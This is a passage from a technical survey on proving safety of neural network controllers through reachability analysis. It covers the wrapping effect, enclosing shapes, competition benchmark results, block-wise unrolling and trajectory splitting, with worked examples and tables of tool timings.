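2. Bound the network's outputs for all states in Sₖ.
3. Apply the environment update to Sₖ and these outputs, and enclose all the resulting states in a simple shape, Sₖ₊₁.
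4. If Sₖ₊₁ contains no bad state, discard Sₖ and repeat from step 2 with Sₖ₊₁.

If the enclosing set Sₖ contains every state reachable at step k, then Sₖ₊₁ contains every state reachable at step k + 1. The system is therefore safe for as long as these sets avoid the bad states. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier needs a step at which the whole set lies inside the goal.

Each pass uses one copy of the network, so 100 steps should take about ten times as long as 10. The time can grow faster than that because wider sets leave more ReLUs undecided, which slows down methods that split on them, and because some shapes need more numbers to describe them after every step.

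The proof fails when an enclosing set contains an unsafe state. Either the system is unsafe, or the set is too large and the only unsafe states in it are unreachable. The set alone is not enough to tell which is true, so the result is "unknown" and does not show that the controller is unsafe. Running the same computation for longer would produce the same set, so the engineer needs tighter bounds, a better shape for the set or a smaller initial set. With enclosing sets, the provable horizon depends mainly on precision instead of solving time.

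Entesari and Fazlyab distinguish propagation error from shape mismatch error. Propagation error comes from loose bounds on the network and the environment, as in the halving example, where interval arithmetic treated the state and the control as unrelated. They reduce it by passing the state through the network along with the control, using the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). A bound propagation tool can then bound the next state as a single output, instead of adding separate bounds on its two parts. Shape mismatch error occurs when the shape chosen for the enclosing set doesn't fit the reachable set, however tight the bounds are.

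### The wrapping effect

The wrapping effect is the growth of error caused by enclosing the reachable set in a simple shape again at each step. A rotation shows it without any network. Let the initial set be the square with corners (±1, ±1), and let each step turn every state by 45 degrees around the origin:

x′ = (x − y)/√2
y′ = (x + y)/√2

Over the square, x − y and x + y both lie between −2 and 2, so x′ and y′ lie between −1.41 and 1.41. The true set is a diamond the same size as the original square. The smallest upright box around it has sides of 2.83 instead of 2, and half its area is unreachable. The next step turns the whole box, including the unreachable corners, and encloses the result in a larger box.

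| Step | Side of the true set | Side of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 |

After eight steps, the true set has turned a full circle and is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. Each box was the smallest that could enclose the previous box after its turn, so all of this growth is shape mismatch error.

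Suppose a state is bad if x is 10 or more. No reachable state has an x above 1.41, so the system is safe forever. But the box reaches x = 8 at step 6 and x = 11.3 at step 7, so the provable horizon is six steps. Starting from a square one tenth as wide raises the horizon only to 13 steps. When errors multiply at every step, the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision, much as an exact solver's horizon grows with the logarithm of its time limit.

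A stable controller does not necessarily prevent this. If each step also shrinks all distances by 10%, the true set is less than half its original width after eight steps, but the box is almost seven times its original width. The boxes shrink only if each step reduces distances by more than about 29%.

Shorter steps make the problem worse because the verifier encloses the same motion more often. A turn by an angle φ of up to 90 degrees multiplies the box's side by cos φ + sin φ. A full circle therefore enlarges the box 16-fold in eight steps, 72-fold in 16 and about 366-fold in 100.

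### Choosing a shape

A box stores only the range of each variable, so it discards all relationships between the variables. It also requires the least computation, because its number of faces grows linearly with the number of state variables.

Polytopes can have faces in any direction. An octagon whose faces point in multiples of 45 degrees would describe the rotating square exactly at every step. In higher dimensions, adding limits on the sum and difference of each pair of variables gives up to 2n² faces for n variables, or eight for two variables and 288 for twelve. A twelve-dimensional box has 24. For each face, the verifier must solve an optimization problem to find how far the next set can extend in that direction.

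Standard methods can take time doubly exponential in the number of dimensions to find the exact faces after even one linear layer. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore choose the face directions first, using the network's weights and the shape of its activation functions, and adapt them at every step.

A zonotope is a hybrid zonotope, as described earlier, without the on-off weights or equations. Rotating it only requires rotating its centre point and directions, so the rotating square causes no error. Undecided ReLUs cause error, and the usual methods add a new direction for each one. To keep the description small, a tool may have to merge directions, which brings back some of the wrapping effect.

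Some tools use more flexible sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which weights can multiply each other, so the sets can have curved edges. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) also tested NNV, whose star sets place linear constraints on the weights.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) explains that a Taylor model is a polynomial plus a worst-case error bound. If the polynomial expresses the current state in terms of the initial one, it preserves links between steps that a box would lose. The error bound still accumulates. A full polynomial of degree 3 has 10 coefficients for two variables and 455 for twelve, and each state variable needs its own polynomial.

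Zhang and colleagues' own tool, DeepNNC, avoids intermediate sets. It treats the state at a chosen time as a function of the initial state and uses a limit on how steep that function can be. For example, if the function equals 1 and 1.2 at the ends of an interval of length 0.1, and is never steeper than 4 in either direction, it can't fall below 0.9 in between. If that bound isn't precise enough, DeepNNC simulates from another starting point and divides the interval.

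On average, DeepNNC was between 37 and 768 times faster than three older tools. However, it handles several dimensions by nesting one search inside another. If each search needed 20 points, two dimensions would take 400 simulations and twelve would take about 4 × 10¹⁵. The slope limit can also grow exponentially with time. DeepNNC estimates this limit locally, so the result is a proof only if the estimate isn't too low.

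### Grid cells and predicates

Another approach divides the state space into regions in advance and builds a graph of which regions the system can reach from each one in a single step. If a search from the initial regions runs out of new regions without reaching an unsafe one, the system is safe for runs of any length.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used a grid for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. The aircraft's state has two variables, its distance from the centre line and its heading error. Dividing each into 128 intervals gives 16,384 cells. At the same resolution, four variables would require 268 million cells, and twelve would require about 2 × 10²⁵.

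Grids have their own wrapping effect. Suppose cells are 1 unit wide and the state moves right by 0.1 units per step. After one step, the states from one cell overlap two cells, and the verifier treats both as fully reachable. After ten steps, it has marked 11 cells as reachable, although the true set has moved by one cell and still fills only one.

Predicate abstraction groups states by logical conditions called predicates, such as x ≤ y, instead of by a fixed grid. The verifier puts two states in the same group if they satisfy exactly the same predicates. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applied this method to neural policies in planning, where the variables are whole numbers and the network picks one of a few actions.

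A robot starts at position 0 on a line of positions 0 to 9. Its policy moves right from positions up to 5 and left from 6 onwards, and position 9 is unsafe. The single predicate x ≥ 5 divides the positions into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9. The robot can move from 4 to 5, so the second group is reachable, and because that group contains position 9, the check raises a false alarm. Adding the predicate x ≥ 7 splits the second group into 5–6 and 7–9. The robot moves from 5 to 6 and from 6 back to 5, so it never reaches the last group. This proves safety for any number of steps, and each check involves only one decision.

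Each SMT query covers one transition between groups, so it needs only one copy of the network. The difficulty is choosing the predicates. p predicates can produce up to 2ᵖ groups, but too few predicates leave large groups, which make each query slow. The 2022 experiments ran fastest with an intermediate number, which the researchers had to find by hand.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their tool starts with no predicates and looks for a path to an unsafe group. If no real trajectory follows that path, the tool adds predicates to rule it out. Sometimes the environment makes the path impossible, and sometimes the required move exists but the policy would choose a different action in that state. In that case, the tool can add predicates that separate that state from another in the same group where the policy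 does choose the required action.

In a comparison with nuXmv, a general model checker, only the new tool proved any policies safe, though nuXmv was sometimes better at finding unsafe paths. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to systems with random outcomes, where it gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

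### Results from the 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP competition provides the broadest comparison of tools that use enclosing sets. In the 2026 report, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. They give no common time limit, and no neuron count for some controllers. The table shows times in seconds for three of the tools on benchmarks where at least one found a proof, plus the unsolved docking task. It leaves out the fourth, immrax, which analyzes a different version of each system.

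| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | not stated | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Car-like vehicle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | not stated | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not stated | 20 | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
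| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 128 | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart and pole | 4 | not stated | 500 | 227.2 (smaller initial set) | unknown | no result |

Enclosing-set methods routinely reach horizons of 20 to 50 steps, compared with ten or fewer for most exact encodings. The 500-step proof took less than four minutes, but it covers only the reduced initial set mentioned earlier. CROWN-Reach's result comes from a benchmark listed as "Balancing", which appears to be the same task. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart-and-pole task is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so more error builds up over the ten seconds.

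A system can be safe even when a tool returns "unknown". For the double pendulum with one controller, CORA could not prove the safety property, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach did. For the quadrotor, CORA and CROWN-Reach found proofs and JuliaReach did not. No choice of shapes was best on every system. To report a violation, a tool needs an actual trajectory that violates the property. CORA, for example, simulates random runs and then confirms any violation with a rigorous calculation. Three tools found violations this way for the airplane and for the double pendulum with its other controller, so no improvement in precision could produce proofs for those two cases.

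The tools often failed quickly. CORA stopped without a verdict after 5.6 seconds on the double pendulum and 95 seconds on the docking task. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property after its developers shrank the initial set to 1% of its width in each of the six variables that vary, or about a trillionth of its original volume.

The docking task has gone unsolved for several years. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this curved condition. That may not fully explain it, because CORA's enclosing set grew enormously while the simulated trajectories stayed stable. JuliaReach found a proof when its developers halved the range of initial velocities.

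Faster software has not changed these limits much. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 in 2026, yet Sasaki and colleagues describe the returning tools' verdicts as essentially unchanged. CORA left the same two benchmarks undecided in both years.

Several of the proofs also depended on dividing the initial set into smaller boxes and analyzing each separately. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor and 640 for the standard navigation controller.

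### Removing the control steps

If frequent control steps cause error to build up, one option is to analyze a controller that acts continuously. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried this with the taxiing aircraft. They measured the share of grid cells from which they could guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway. The share was 90% at one decision per second, 89% at two, 76% at ten and 0% at 100. With continuous control it was 84%.

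One method replaces the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error range. The controller and the physics then form one differential equation, and CORA can compute its reachable set. The analysis still advances through time in steps, but their length no longer depends on how often the controller acts.

The linear function must be valid wherever the aircraft might go during a step, and that region is unknown in advance. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimate the region from random simulations, enlarge it, and fit the function to the network's outputs there. If CORA's reachable set leaves the region, they enlarge it again and repeat the fit.

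The 84% figure is a weaker guarantee than it appears, because the error ranges still need proof. For about 80% of the cells, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, nnenum, could neither confirm the range nor find a violation. Most of the α,β-CROWN queries timed out even with a 12-hour limit. Most of the remaining cells passed, but in a few the network's output went about 5% beyond the range. Widening all the ranges by 10% lowered the figure to 83%, but the verification problem remained.

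A proof for continuous control also does not automatically apply to a real controller, which usually reads the state at fixed times and holds its output in between. In the competition, immrax assumed that the network responds continuously. It proved the cruise control property in 0.12 seconds. It found a violation for the single pendulum, however, while the other three tools proved the pendulum safe with a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds.

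## Unrolling a few steps at a time

Unrolling preserves every dependency between steps, but the query soon takes too long to solve. Concrete reachability is fast, but its enclosing sets soon become too large. A compromise is to unroll a few steps jointly, enclose the states reachable at the end of this block in a simple set, and start the next block from that set.

### What a block costs

Suppose each added step triples the solving time, so a joint query over m steps takes 3ᵐ units. Solving 20 steps at once would take 3²⁰ units, or about 3.5 billion. Solving them in four blocks of five would take 4 × 3⁵ = 972 units.

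| Steps per block | Blocks | Joins between blocks | Time for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 405 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 972 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 118,098 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 3,486,784,401 |

With a fixed block length, doubling the horizon only doubles the verification time, as long as later blocks are no harder to verify than earlier ones. In practice, later blocks may be harder because they start from wider sets.

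These times also cover only the state at the end of each block. If a property must hold at every step, the verifier must also run shorter queries from the start of each block. For a block of five steps, all five queries take 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 units, or 1,452 for all four blocks.

Each join can also add wrapping error. In the earlier example of a square that turns by 45 degrees per step, enclosing it in an upright box at every step makes the box 4,096 times too wide after 24 steps. With blocks of three, the square turns by 135 degrees between joins and the box ends up 16 times too wide. With blocks of two, the square turns by 90 degrees between joins, so the box fits exactly each time and adds no error. A longer block can therefore give a worse result than a shorter one, depending on how the shape is oriented at the joins.

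### Joint analysis and repeated one-step analysis

Symbolic reachability, also called one-shot analysis, bounds a later state directly in terms of an earlier one, through all the copies in between. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) proved that, for many verifiers, one-shot analysis never gives looser bounds than repeated one-step analysis.

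The verifier bounds x₂ jointly by searching for the worst combination of x₀, x₁, x₂ and neuron values that satisfies the constraints of both network copies. With a join at step 1, the second search can start from any x₁ in the enclosing set, including values that no x₀ produces. The search with the join therefore allows every combination that the joint search allows, and perhaps others, so its worst case is at least as bad.

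The same argument applies to a join at any step, so removing a join never loosens the final bounds if the other joins stay where they are. Switching from blocks of two to blocks of three also moves some joins, which is why it could loosen the bounds for the rotating square.

The proof requires a verifier that describes each layer with separate constraints. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks do this, as do verifiers that use the triangle relaxation.

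Backward bound propagation also has this problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method starts at the output and replaces each layer's values with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer, until only the input remains.

The proof does not cover forward bound propagation, which works in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues found a counterexample in a network that imitates an oscillator, where joint forward propagation gave looser bounds than repeated one-step analysis.

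Joint analysis also gave tighter bounds than repeated one-step analysis on a network with two layers of 100 ReLUs that imitates a cart and pole together with its controller. The one-step boxes soon became too wide to be useful, and the comparison shows only eight steps of them. The joint bounds were still informative after 30 steps. Joint analysis took 161.3 seconds of solver time for the first eight steps, compared with 3.1 seconds for one-step analysis.

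Joint analysis does not always reach a long horizon. In a second cart-and-pole model, with disturbances and a weaker relaxation, both methods became too loose after three steps. Enclosing sets with more faces also narrow the gap between the methods, because less precision is lost at each join. Chen and colleagues recommend making the joint query as long as time and memory allow. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues still presents reachability as repeated one-step bounding.

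### Controllers that use camera images

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) measured the effect of block length on two vehicles that use camera images. They replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images, because no one can mathematically describe every image a camera might produce in a given state. The generator takes the vehicle's state and a few numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. Each unrolled step therefore adds a copy of the generator, a copy of the controller and a new set of these numbers. The proofs apply to generated images and may not hold for real ones.

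The method uses a grid of cells like the one described earlier. From the current set of cells, the verifier computes the states reachable after 1, 2, …, m steps and marks every cell they touch. The cells marked at step m become the start of the next block of m steps. If a block ends with the same cells it started from, the result holds for runs of any length.

The first vehicle is the taxiing aircraft from the previous section, which steers once per second. The baseline, an older method, bounds the steering command separately and then combines it with the state as if the two were unrelated. Cai and colleagues analyzed the networks and the physics together, in blocks of one or two steps.

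| Method | Cells reached from a single cell after two steps | Reachable cells once the set stops changing | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 | 661 | not stated |
| One-step blocks | 40 | 383 | 51 |
| Two-step blocks | 25 | 240 | 3,955 |

Analyzing the networks and the physics together removed 278 cells from the final set. Removing every second join eliminated another 143 but made the analysis 77 times slower, partly because Cai and colleagues used nnenum, which computes the exact outputs of a ReLU network. They had tried α,β-CROWN, but its first bounds on the steering angle were so wide that the tangent function in the physics had no finite bound.

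The extra precision can determine whether a proof succeeds. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, they could still use two-step blocks to prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, but the proof no longer succeeded with one-step blocks or the baseline.

The second vehicle has to stop before it hits a stationary car. Its state is the distance to that car, up to 60 metres, and its own speed, up to 30 metres per second. The grid has 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. In the main experiment, a convolutional network, a type often used for images, controls the brakes 20 times per second. Cai and colleagues used α,β-CROWN here because the networks were too large for exact analysis.

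Simulations found unsafe trajectories from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. One-step blocks proved none of the other cells safe, two-step blocks proved 384 safe, and three-step blocks proved 2,669 safe. Three-step blocks left 3,868 cells undecided.

One-step blocks failed even for a vehicle almost 60 metres from the stationary car and moving at 0.3 metres per second. The vehicle travels only 1.5 centimetres in one step, but because of the wrapping effect of grids, each join can move the front of the reachable set forward by a whole cell, or 60 centimetres, until the set reaches the car.

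### Why slower control was easier to verify

Cai and colleagues then let the controller act less often. They also tested a controller with transformer layers at 10 Hz.

| Controller | Unsafe in simulation | Proved, one-step blocks | Proved, two-step blocks | Proved, three-step blocks | Undecided after three-step blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
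| Convolutional, 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

(The study's appendix appears to swap the labels for 5 Hz and 20 Hz. The order here matches the percentages in its main text.)

In simulations, slower control made the vehicle slightly less safe. But each step lasts longer, so the vehicle travels further between joins, and the verifier rounds up the reachable set to whole cells fewer times over the same distance.

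For the convolutional controller, the number of proved cells depends almost entirely on how much time a block covers. With 0.1-second blocks, the verifier proved 384 cells using two steps at 20 Hz and 390 using one step at 10 Hz. With 0.2-second blocks, it proved 2,892 cells using two steps at 10 Hz and 2,859 using one step at 5 Hz. Halving the control frequency therefore had about the same effect as doubling the number of unrolled steps, but without the extra copies of the network. The proofs at 5 Hz apply only if the real controller also runs at 5 Hz.

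This matches what ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found for the taxiing aircraft.

Longer blocks took more time, but the increase was much smaller than for the aircraft, probably because α,β-CROWN computes bounds instead of exact sets. At 10 Hz, the convolutional controller took 125 hours with one-step blocks, 169 with two-step blocks and 374 with three-step blocks. The transformer took 2,631, 3,113 and 3,609 hours, so tripling the block length added only 37%. Even so, Cai and colleagues found it impractical to unroll more than three steps.

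Both vehicles have only two state variables. Cai and colleagues warn that verification time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables, because the verifier has to analyze every cell.

### OVERT and the choice of block length

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2022) unrolls systems with nonlinear physics a few steps at a time. Its tool, OVERTVerify, breaks each formula into functions of one variable and puts piecewise-linear bounds above and below each one. It can then solve a single mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that covers both the physics and the ReLU controller.

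Air resistance, for example, depends on the square of a car's speed v. For v between 0 and 2, the line 2v is an upper bound on v², but it exceeds v² by up to 1. Bending the line at v = 1, so that it touches the curve there, reduces the largest gap to 0.25. Adding more bends tightens the bound but makes the MILP larger. The method places the bends where they minimize the area between the bound and the curve.

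*OVERT* calls working in blocks hybrid-symbolic reachability. A verifier can also put the unsafe region directly into a joint query, which produces fewer false alarms because it avoids the looseness of enclosing the final states in a box.

Someone still has to choose the block lengths. Presentation slides hosted by JuMP, a project that develops software for formulating optimization problems, call hand-tuned schedules impractical and propose searching for the longest joint query that fits a given time budget.

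*TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) developed this idea into an algorithm that decides during the analysis when to run a slow symbolic query and when a fast concrete one is enough. For nonlinear systems with neural network controllers, it produced sets with about the same error as the baseline in 20% to 70% less time. At the growth rate of 3 per step used above, a 70% saving leaves time for about one extra step per block.

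### OvertPoly's longer blocks

OvertPoly (2025) encloses functions of several variables on a grid. For cruise control, leaving out the irrelevant parts of each step reduced its time from 186 seconds to 12.

Akinwande and colleagues used concrete reachability for the three easier systems in their main comparison. The car-like vehicle needed five joint blocks of ten steps each. The times given earlier for this 50-step proof are totals for the five blocks, so they do not show that either tool can unroll 50 steps at once. OvertPoly was four times as fast as OVERTVerify, but its final set had about 60% more volume.

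They also tested longer joint queries on a version of the attitude control benchmark, which has six state variables. OVERTVerify took more than three hours at a depth of three steps, while OvertPoly took less than three hours even at 20. At that depth, however, OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's. A deeper query is less useful if its encoding loses the precision that unrolling is meant to preserve.

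### How CLIPPER works

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al., September 2026) replaced the MILPs with bound propagation and branch and bound. Its tool, CLIPPER, represents the whole unrolled horizon as one graph that contains both the enclosures of the physics and the copies of the controller.

Bound propagation requires linear bounds, so CLIPPER replaces each piecewise-linear enclosure with a single lower bound and a single upper bound. For v between 0 and 2, for example, v² lies between 2v − 1 and 2v, which are 1 apart. These bounds are looser than the original enclosure but much quicker to process. They also work with controllers that don't use ReLUs, which OvertPoly and OVERTVerify can't handle.

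The analysis begins with a concrete pass that computes a box for the state at every step. These boxes may already prove the property. The joint analysis can't start without them, because they give the range over which each enclosure and each neuron's linear bounds must be valid.

If the concrete boxes fail the check at some step, CLIPPER bounds the state at that step symbolically. It propagates linear bounds through the graph in terms of the initial state and all the disturbances, which preserves relationships between variables and between steps. These bounds still depend on the concrete pass, because a wide box at step 10 makes the linear bounds there loose.

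CLIPPER can narrow a range by splitting it. Cutting the speed range at v = 1 gives two bands of height 0.25 instead of one of height 1. Ordinary verifiers split the initial set or the phase of a ReLU, but CLIPPER can also split the state at an intermediate step. Splitting the speed at step 15 narrows it directly, whereas halving one variable in the initial set may barely narrow it, because the speed may depend on several variables by then.

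After such a split, CLIPPER repeats the concrete pass from each half and computes new bounds for the remaining steps. The proof succeeds when both halves are verified, since every trajectory goes through one of them. To choose a split, CLIPPER estimates how strongly each candidate affects the bound that needs improving.

The gain from intermediate splits was modest. With a budget of 96 pieces, they reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 for the car-like vehicle and 1.7 for attitude control, compared with splitting only the initial set. The vehicle has four state variables and attitude control has six, so both factors correspond to a set about 8% narrower in each dimension. The analysis took 25% longer for the vehicle and 15% longer for attitude control.

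### CLIPPER's results

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 12 benchmarks of the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition and report that it solved ten. Four of the properties are false in their version of the systems, and those counted as solved if CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. Of the eight properties that hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA, the closest competitor, proved five.

The table shows the eight true properties, with times in seconds. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify do not support the last five because the controllers use functions other than ReLU.

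| Benchmark | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 2.0 |
| Car-like vehicle | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | not proved |
| Navigation, standard controller | 30 | 865.1 | unsupported | unsupported | 265.1 |
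| Navigation, robust controller | 30 | 105.5 | unsupported | unsupported | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 50 | not proved | unsupported | unsupported | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | not proved | unsupported | unsupported | not proved |

For the car-like vehicle, CLIPPER was about 50 times as fast as OvertPoly and 207 times as fast as OVERTVerify. Part of this speedup probably comes from CLIPPER's use of a graphics processor.

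CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the vehicle and on both navigation tasks. In all three, the heading changes and the reachable set rotates. CLIPPER reports each set as an upright box, so it needs more splits to offset the wrapping effect. CORA's zonotopes can rotate with the set. Akinwande and colleagues plan to try more flexible shapes in CLIPPER.

The controllers caused little of the difficulty. In the first concrete pass for the car-like vehicle, only 7 of the 500 ReLUs were undecided. CLIPPER can split ReLU phases, but it never did so on any of the 12 benchmarks, because the expected improvement from splitting the states was always larger. These results therefore provide little evidence of how CLIPPER would perform on a controller with hundreds of undecided ReLUs per step.

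CLIPPER made less progress on Cai and colleagues' braking vehicle, which has much larger networks. It settled 1,116 of the 3,868 cells left undecided at 20 Hz. Apparently 1,105 of these needed no network analysis. The controller can't accelerate the vehicle and drag always slows it a little, so a slow vehicle that is far enough away will stop in time whatever the network outputs. Reachability analysis would then account for only the other 11 cells. Akinwande and colleagues expect that the 2,752 remaining cells will need splits on ReLU phases as well.

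### Proofs about a discretised system

CLIPPER's proofs are about a simplified version of the physics. The competition describes motion in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues ran all the tools on a discrete-time version, with the same kind of update rule as in the pendulum example. A proof for this version does not automatically apply to the real system.

CLIPPER's lead of one proof over CORA holds only for the discretised systems. CORA proved neither the attitude control nor the quadrotor property in the discretised version, but it proved both in the 2026 competition, where it treated the physics as continuous.

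The time a proof covers also depends on the step length. *Closing the Loop* lists steps of 1 second for the cart with the rotating weight. With this update rule, steps that long would take the cart's position out of the safe range by the third step from every permitted start, so the property would be false. The earlier OvertPoly paper lists steps of 0.1 seconds and gives the same running times for OvertPoly and OVERTVerify. CLIPPER's 20-step proof for the cart therefore probably uses 0.1-second steps and covers 2 seconds of motion, compared with 20 seconds in the competition.

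## Splitting trajectories into separately proved parts

The proof for a block of steps still has to cover every starting state and every disturbance at once. To divide this work, a verifier can group trajectories by where they start or by what the environment does along the way, and prove each group safe separately. Splitting trajectories in time shortens each query, and if an engineer fixes in advance which states may connect one part to the next, a few short proofs can cover trajectories of any length.

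### Splitting by initial state

To split by initial state, the verifier cuts the initial set into pieces and proves the property for all trajectories from each piece. Every trajectory starts in the initial set, so if the pieces cover that set, the proofs cover every trajectory. Ten pieces per axis give 10,000 boxes in four dimensions and a trillion in twelve.

Longer horizons usually need smaller boxes, although the number of boxes does not depend directly on the number of steps. In the earlier example of the rotating square, cutting the initial square into 100 smaller ones extends the provable horizon from six steps to 12. The box around each piece grows by a factor of √2 per step, so each added step needs pieces √2 times narrower, which doubles their number in two dimensions. In twelve dimensions, the same error growth would multiply the number of pieces by 64 per step.

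At the size of the reduced initial set in JuliaReach's quadrotor proof, covering the full set would take about a trillion boxes.

Sometimes a single cut is enough for any number of steps. For example, when the halving system starts between −1 and 2, cutting that interval at zero gives two pieces, and within each piece every ReLU in every copy is either always active or always inactive.

Verifiers therefore try to split only the pieces that fail. Marzari and colleagues note that this can still take an exponential number of verification calls in the worst case. Hosseini and colleagues include adaptive splitting in their method and report bounded checks about ten times faster than the previous best, but that figure does not isolate the effect of splitting.

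### Splitting by the environment's choices

Some environments have several possible next states. For example, a robot may slip on ice, or a pilot may respond strongly or weakly to a warning. With three options at each step, there are 3ᵏ sequences of options, or paths, over k steps. The verifier proves separately for each path that no trajectory along it reaches a bad state. Each trajectory follows one of these paths, so together the proofs cover every trajectory.

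Ten steps give 59,049 paths, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Covering every ten-step path from each of 10,000 starting boxes would require about 590 million proofs.

This argument needs a finite list of options. If a pilot may choose any acceleration within a range, the verifier has to divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as an option, because checking individual accelerations proves nothing about the values between them.

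VENMAS, an open-source tool for ReLU controllers, can split a query by path or encode all the paths in a single MILP. It checks properties written in a bounded temporal logic, which describes what happens within a fixed number of steps. AXᵏ p means that p holds after k steps on every path, and EXᵏ p means that it does on at least one. Engineers can also nest these operators, so AX EX p means that, whatever the environment does first, at least one of its next choices leads to p.

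One path is enough to violate a safety property, so the single MILP can use binary variables to select an option at each step, and its size grows linearly with k. For properties that mix "every path" and "some path", the MILP may need a separate copy of the remaining steps for each option, so its size can grow exponentially.

If VENMAS splits by path, it computes bounds along each path and calls the MILP solver only if they leave a violation possible. Its developers tested both methods on a robot that crosses a frozen lake with nine tiles, two of which are holes. The robot starts on a known tile and chooses a direction, but it may slip to the left or right of that direction. Its network has two layers of 32 ReLUs. These are the times for proving that it avoids the holes, with a one-hour limit:

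| Steps | Paths | Single MILP (s) | Split by path (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 729 | 241 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 915 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 3,476 | 10.3 |
| 9 | 19,683 | timeout | 32.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | timeout | 111 |

Splitting raised the provable horizon from eight steps to at least ten. Its running time roughly tripled with each step, as did the number of paths, so it would probably reach the one-hour limit after about 13 steps.

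The single MILP was slow because its bounds had to cover all three possible next tiles at once. On a fixed path, the robot's tile is known, so VENMAS could discard every path without calling the solver.

But path splitting also repeats a lot of work, because it treats two trajectories separately even after they reach the same state. All 59,049 paths end on at most nine tiles, and a tool that stored the reachable tiles after each step would need to run the network only once per tile.

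### When a single encoding is faster

The developers also tested VENMAS on an aircraft collision benchmark that is also used in the ARCH-COMP competition. Once per second, one of nine small networks advises the pilot how to climb or descend, and the previous advice determines which network runs. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k steps. VENMAS allows the pilot three accelerations for each piece of advice, so its proofs cover only those three.

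For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, it found a violation at step 3 when the pilot always accelerates at a quarter of gravity. This agrees with the competition result.

Here the single MILP was usually faster. For the seven gentlest of the twelve initial descents, it resolved the ten-step query in under 3 seconds, while splitting took about 170 to 180 seconds. The bounds stayed tight even after ten steps, so the solver had little work to do, while splitting still required checking the paths one at a time.

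The steeper descents were harder for both methods. At −39.5 feet per second, the single MILP took 1,302 seconds and the split took 1,109 with eight parallel processes. At −40, the single MILP was faster again, taking 1,761 seconds while the split took 2,167. At −43.5, neither finished within an hour.

In 2020, splitting had looked faster in an earlier version of the tool. For a climb rate of −19.5, the single encoding timed out after two hours at four steps, while the parallel split finished six steps in 13 minutes. The developers then tightened the bounds and left out networks for advice that could not occur. With these changes, the single encoding took 0.18 seconds for six steps, so most of splitting's original advantage came from being compared with a weak encoding.

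### Contracts between segments

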